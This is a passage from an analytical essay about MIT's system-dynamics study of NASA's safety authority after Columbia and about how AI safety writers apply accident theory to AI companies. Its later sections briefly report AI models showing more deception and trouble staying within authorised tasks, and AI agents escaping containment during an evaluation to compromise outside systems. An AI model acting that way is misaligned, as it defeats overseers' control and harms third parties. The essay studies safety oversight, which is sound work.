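Warrant holders had a separate budget and chain of command, which shielded them from a programme's cost and schedule pressures. Trusted agents lacked this protection because they worked for both a project and a warrant holder. An agent whose project was behind schedule might also have to tell a warrant holder that it had a safety problem. Even an honest agent could miss warning signs when overloaded with both jobs.

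This fundamentally weakened the ITA, since a warrant holder's decisions could be only as good as the information behind them. In the simulations, too, the ITA's performance depended heavily on the quality of analyses by safety staff at NASA and its contractors. NASA's July 2005 procedures let trusted agents charge their work for a warrant holder to a central fund, but the agents still had project deadlines to meet.

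In the seventh and last step, the group listed findings and recommendations to NASA, covering changes to the ITA's policies and structure and the indicators it should monitor. The full list is in the June 2005 report, not in the two later summaries. The summaries say that the structure for safety decisions should evolve according to a plan, and their analysis supports distributing technical decisions more widely and tracking the quality of the ITA's recruits. Stephen Friedenthal, a member of the group, later built a prototype "flight simulator" that let users change the model's inputs and follow the indicators on a risk chart.

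### What NASA did with the ITA

NASA was already changing the ITA within weeks of receiving the study. In *Risks Associated with NASA's Plan for Technical Authority* (2005), published on 19 August, the NASA Office of Inspector General warned that the planned structure posed some risks to independence. One risk, as summarised in the office's *Semiannual Report* (2005), was how NASA would integrate engineering standards with safety standards so that both kinds of concern received proper attention. The Inspector General made no recommendation about the ITA because NASA was revising it.

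The Inspector General was firmer about the Shuttle's safety staff. The Columbia board had wanted headquarters to fund them and hold direct authority over them, and NASA had done neither. He recommended that NASA's chief safety officer demonstrate that the field centres had healthy and independent oversight, and NASA's management agreed.

By November, NASA's Inspector General had warned in *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2005) that the revised ITA might not match what the board had envisioned if its independence came from the directors of the field centres. Those directors would have to keep strictly to their institutional duties and stay out of the informal chains of command that had contributed to the loss of Columbia.

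NASA went ahead with this approach. Under Administrator Michael Griffin, it began to phase out the warrant holders and moved their authority into the existing engineering departments and the chief engineers of individual projects. Griffin explained in an April 2006 email that technical authority would run through the centre directors, separately from programme managers, and that the two lines would meet only at the top of the agency. Programme managers could not change the technical requirements for safe operation. By 2008, according to NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, the agency had three technical authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine.

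The new arrangement spread technical decisions among more people, which the bottleneck analysis had supported, though there is no sign that NASA chose it for that reason. It also removed much of the separation that the Columbia board had wanted, because a centre director is responsible for sound engineering but also has an interest in the success of the programmes that bring work to the centre.

These events are a poor test of the model. The simulations cover decades, but NASA began replacing the warrant holders in less than a year. The ITA ended because a new administrator reorganised it, not through the lost credibility, frequent accidents and many waivers that the model had predicted for unsuccessful versions. The 200 runs could not have produced this outcome because they varied the ITA's settings but always kept the ITA in existence, which is a serious omission in a model of a government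 agency.

The Shuttle's later record does not settle the matter either, because it is consistent with both a safer programme and one that had not improved. The Shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, without another fatal accident. But two vehicles had been lost in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss was already about 68 percent.

Crippen and colleagues reported that schedule pressure persisted while the fleet was grounded after Columbia. As early as September 2003, seven months after the accident, NASA was leaving out specific technical work because it would not fit the schedule. This counts slightly against the underlying Shuttle model, in which concern for safety overtakes concern for performance during a grounding. Safety may still have had a higher priority than before, but the relief from the old pressures was shorter or weaker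 than in the simulation.

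## How writers on AI safety use the NASA work

Writers on AI safety draw on Leveson's general theory of accidents far more than on her group's simulation of NASA. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites several of her books and articles and recommends STAMP, but does not cite the 2005 study. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses a hazard analysis method based on STAMP and relies on the handbook that Leveson and John Thomas wrote for it in 2018. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) discusses NASA at length but relies on the sociologist Diane Vaughan and does not cite Leveson.

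The closest link to the simulation is an indirect one, through a 2009 article by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Kroll and colleagues cite it to support the view that extra controls can make a system safer if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system. A related text, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, contains the simplified Columbia diagram and lists the ITA study among the method's applications. The AI papers' arguments don't depend on the simulation, so neither its results nor its weaknesses affect how strong those arguments are.

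### What the AI papers argue about safety culture

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made an early attempt to apply Leveson's ideas to AI. His chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons from her work. The central one is that developers cannot make an AI system safe through model design alone, because safety also depends on who uses the system, where, and under what institutions. In *AI Safety Is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe criticised the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, on similar grounds. He thought it treated safety too much as a technical property, with organisations and institutions added on afterwards.

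Kroll and colleagues take up the same argument and look for organisational habits that preceded earlier disasters. One habit, which they call "permanent rush cultures", is making up for delays by cutting safety work. At Chernobyl, the plant postponed a safety test for many hours, into the night, so that nearby factories could meet their quarterly production targets. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how hazardous conditions had become. Kroll and colleagues see the same habit in talk of an "AI race", in rapid product cycles, and in companies releasing unfinished products that others come to depend on.

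Another habit is suppressing bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll and colleagues recommend giving critics a formal role but warn that this achieves little if the critics lack independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was insincere.

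Kroll and colleagues disagree with the MIT group's hypothesis that organisations can engineer their safety culture, though they don't mention it. They follow the sociologist Susan Silbey, who objects to treating culture as something engineers can install like an operating system. In their view, culture affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, but whether those actions succeed depends on authority and incentives. Their position is the more cautious one, and it fits what happened to the ITA, because NASA removed the warrant holders before anyone could tell whether the agency's culture had changed.

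Writers on AI safety take their most practical example from the software industry. Large internet companies give each service an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that must work 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, the team delays new features. Managers can overrule this, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The rule works because managers agree to the limit before they are under pressure to launch.

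An error budget would be harder to apply to catastrophic accidents. Outages cost a company money and happen often enough for it to tally them. A company that has never had a catastrophe has no running total it can use to decide when to stop.

### Missing duties and drifting safeguards

Carlucci and colleagues apply systems-safety methods to an AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They base their description of a generic company on published safety policies, other company documents and regulations. They then look for duties that nobody clearly holds, much as the MIT group did with the ITA.

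The documents named no owner for four duties, including assessing catastrophic risks and deciding when to pause or restrict an AI system. They also described controls on access and on what the agent may do, but not who keeps the policies behind those controls up to date. They named someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these duties internally without saying so, so their finding is only that outsiders cannot check the arrangements.

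Writers on AI safety also describe how safeguards could weaken together. Staff could grant exceptions to permission rules and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while review requirements stay the same as the amount of AI-written code grows. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but all of them respond to the same pressure for productivity.

The danger is that the safeguards begin to miss the same problems. Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous changes. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of those changes get past both, but if they miss exactly the same changes, the second check adds nothing and 10 percent still get through.

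Carlucci and colleagues inferred this pattern from public documents and have not confirmed it at any company. They suggest that auditors look for it by tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, and the volume of AI-written code relative to reviewers' capacity. Permission exceptions resemble Shuttle waivers, which were a lagging indicator in the ITA simulation, so they may give a late warning. Reviewers' workload looks more promising because it can show that a backlog is likely before one forms.

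### Vaughan's explanation and the MIT group's objection

Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance to explain the Challenger accident. When an unexpected problem appears and nothing terrible happens, people gradually come to treat the problem as normal. Vaughan's *System Effects* applies the idea to both Shuttle accidents. Damage to the O-ring seals, and later damage from foam, was worse on some flights than on others, so engineers kept thinking they had understood or fixed the problem. When the damage became frequent, engineers found its regularity reassuring.

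Vaughan adds two conditions that allowed this to continue. First, schedules and budgets left no time or money for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the Shuttle seemed to tolerate. The second was "structural secrecy", in which the organisation's structure keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody is concealing it. Senior reviewers depended on project engineers for information, and the safety staff could not run their own tests.

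Leveson and colleagues objected in 2005 that this theory oversimplifies engineering and offers little practical guidance. Marais makes the case in detail, using the second Shuttle flight in 1981, when hot gas eroded one O-ring by 0.053 inches but the seal held. Engineers attributed the damage to a defect in the surrounding putty and began tests. Marais argues that the seal had still met its requirements and that the risk had not increased, since only the evidence about it had changed. Complex machines deviate from expectations all the time, and it is easy to pick out the fatal deviation afterwards. In her view, NASA unknowingly accepted a high risk because its analysis was inadequate, rather than knowingly accepting more risk.

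This objection is partly mistaken, because Vaughan does not claim that NASA knowingly gambled. She writes that the O-ring and foam problems did not look like danger signals at the time, though they did in retrospect. In another account of her research, she says she concluded that the Challenger accident resulted from mistake, not misconduct. Marais writes that NASA came to see some behaviour as acceptable without adequate data, which is very close to Vaughan's description.

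The complaint about practical guidance is stronger. Vaughan worked on the staff of the Columbia board and presents the independent authority it recommended as a remedy for structural secrecy, so her approach was at least compatible with a specific reform. But she concedes that the board's directions for changing culture were vague and that NASA's leaders didn't know how to carry them out. NASA hired a contractor to survey its staff, and only 40 percent responded. The MIT model at least gave managers a way to compare policies, though the comparison depended on the modellers' assumptions.

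Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's theory to AI companies through four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. The first two closely match loops in the Columbia diagram. Barkett and colleagues call for safety staff who can stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and for written answers to safety objections.

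Marais's objection may be stronger for AI than it was for the Shuttle. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that with AI systems it is often unclear whether a behaviour is normal or a worrying anomaly. Their advice to investigate anomalies systematically is sensible, but a company that sees thousands of odd outputs also needs a way to decide which ones to investigate.

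They propose a useful test. If companies are normalising deviance, revisions to their safety policies should become more permissive and follow competitive events, such as a rival's release. If they are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. Researchers could check this in public documents, and the result could count against the theory. But a new model often brings competition and safety information at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one led to a revision.

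### Comparing the Shuttle programme with AI companies

**Launch rate and release pace.** Releasing AI models doesn't wear them out as launches wear out Shuttles, so the part of the NASA model that covers Shuttle ageing has no obvious counterpart in AI. But releases, like launches, take up staff time, and people preparing the next release have less time to study the last one.

In one case from 2026, safety concerns outweighed schedule pressure. Reuters reported in September ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports") that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised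 tasks. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

This counts against the claim that AI companies always put speed first. But it is only one decision, and it sacrificed fairly little, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in "AI #195" (2026). A company holding back a model for a year while its rivals moved ahead would be stronger evidence.

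**Perceived success.** NASA's managers drew confidence from safe flights. According to Barkett and colleagues, AI companies draw it from good test scores and from earlier models that caused no disaster. But an AI company can run a complete model thousands of times before release, which NASA could not do with a Shuttle, so it has more chances to discover a problem before the public does, provided it tests for the right things.

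Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another organisation's live systems. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months later. This sequence resembles the aftermath of a simulated Shuttle accident, but the timing alone doesn't show that the incident influenced the decision. It would be more informative to see whether OpenAI keeps its stricter requirements after a year or two without trouble, because in the simulation concern fades soon after flights resume.

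One loop in the Shuttle model links fear of reporting to a false sense of safety. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

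Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

This loop depends less on who is right than on what the remaining staff believe. OpenAI could have had proper grounds and still have made other employees more afraid to raise concerns. The number of safety concerns staff raised before and after October would be some evidence, although a fall could also mean there were fewer problems to report. An anonymous survey would help show whether fear or fewer problems explained a fall.

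**Power of the safety staff.** In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor"). The White House announced the deadline, which puts into practice commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary in "What's In A Name?" (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to appoint people before they know what standards those people will apply.

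NASA's history suggests that having a safety team is easier than keeping it effective. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe how NASA's post-Apollo safety programme kept its name while most of its important functions disappeared or went to contractors. The new AI safety teams will matter much more if they can delay a release and if the managers responsible for that release do not control the teams' budgets.

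An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor is in much the same position as the Shuttle programme, which bought its own safety services. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who have another source of funding, don't depend on the developer's cooperation for access, and can publish what they find. An auditor without these protections could still catch serious problems, but would have more to lose by reporting them.

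### Where the analogy weakens

The biggest difference is commercial rivalry. No competitor was flying Shuttles of its own, whereas an AI company reacts to what its rivals do, and they react to it. A simple pair of equations, which is not part of the MIT model, shows why this matters. Let *P* and *Q* be the pressure to release at two similar companies:

dP/dt = g + kQ − aP  and  dQ/dt = g + kP − aQ

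Here *g* is pressure from investors and customers, *k* is how strongly each company reacts to the other, and *a* is how quickly pressure fades. If *k* is smaller than *a*, pressure at both companies settles at g/(a − k). With *g* and *a* both equal to 1, pressure settles at 1 when the companies ignore each other (*k* = 0), at 2 when *k* is 0.5, and at 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* reaches 1, pressure grows without limit.

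A simulation of a single AI company could therefore badly underestimate the pressure on that company. The equations also suggest that a safety rule covering all the main competitors would do more than the same rule at one company, because each would have less reason to react to the others.

Competition can also favour safety. Kroll and colleagues point out that leading AI developers are in demand and change employers when they think a company isn't serious about safety, so a company that neglects it may lose some of its best people. This effect is probably weaker than the pressure to release, since competitors also offer money, computing power and interesting work.

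Fast-changing products are another difficulty. NASA flew the same basic vehicle for 30 years, while AI companies replace their models within months. Marais notes that organisations learn best from incidents when their technology changes slowly, and that lessons from an old technology often don't apply to the one that replaces it. An AI company's employees and procedures may last longer than its models, so lessons about who can stop a release should stay useful longer than lessons about how a particular model fails.

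There are also few catastrophic AI accidents to learn from, whereas the MIT group had detailed investigations of two lost Shuttles. Barkett and colleagues admit that the full evidence for their theory appears only after a disaster, and that the signs they see today, such as safety researchers resigning and companies revising their policies, are also consistent with organisations that are learning. They acknowledge too that AI companies discuss their own risks much more openly than NASA did.

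How much this matters depends on the harm. Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on speculative future catastrophes and concentrate mainly on harms that already occur. One of their examples is a healthcare model that used spending as a measure of illness and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system spends less. Researchers can count such harms and see whether an organisation reduces them. Carlucci and colleagues study loss of control over AI, for which they find no catastrophic precedents.

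None of these papers simulates how an AI company changes over time, as the MIT group did for NASA. Dulac and colleagues list applications of the method outside spaceflight, including pharmaceutical safety and outpatient surgery at a Boston hospital. The main obstacle to simulating an AI company is the lack of public data. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank the hazards they found, because companies do not publish the incident histories and workloads that a ranking would need.

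An AI company could build its own modest version of the model, starting with the backlog of AI-written code awaiting review, the time reviewers have, and the exceptions managers grant when the backlog delays a release. The company could then check the simulation against its own logs, which the MIT group never did with NASA's records.
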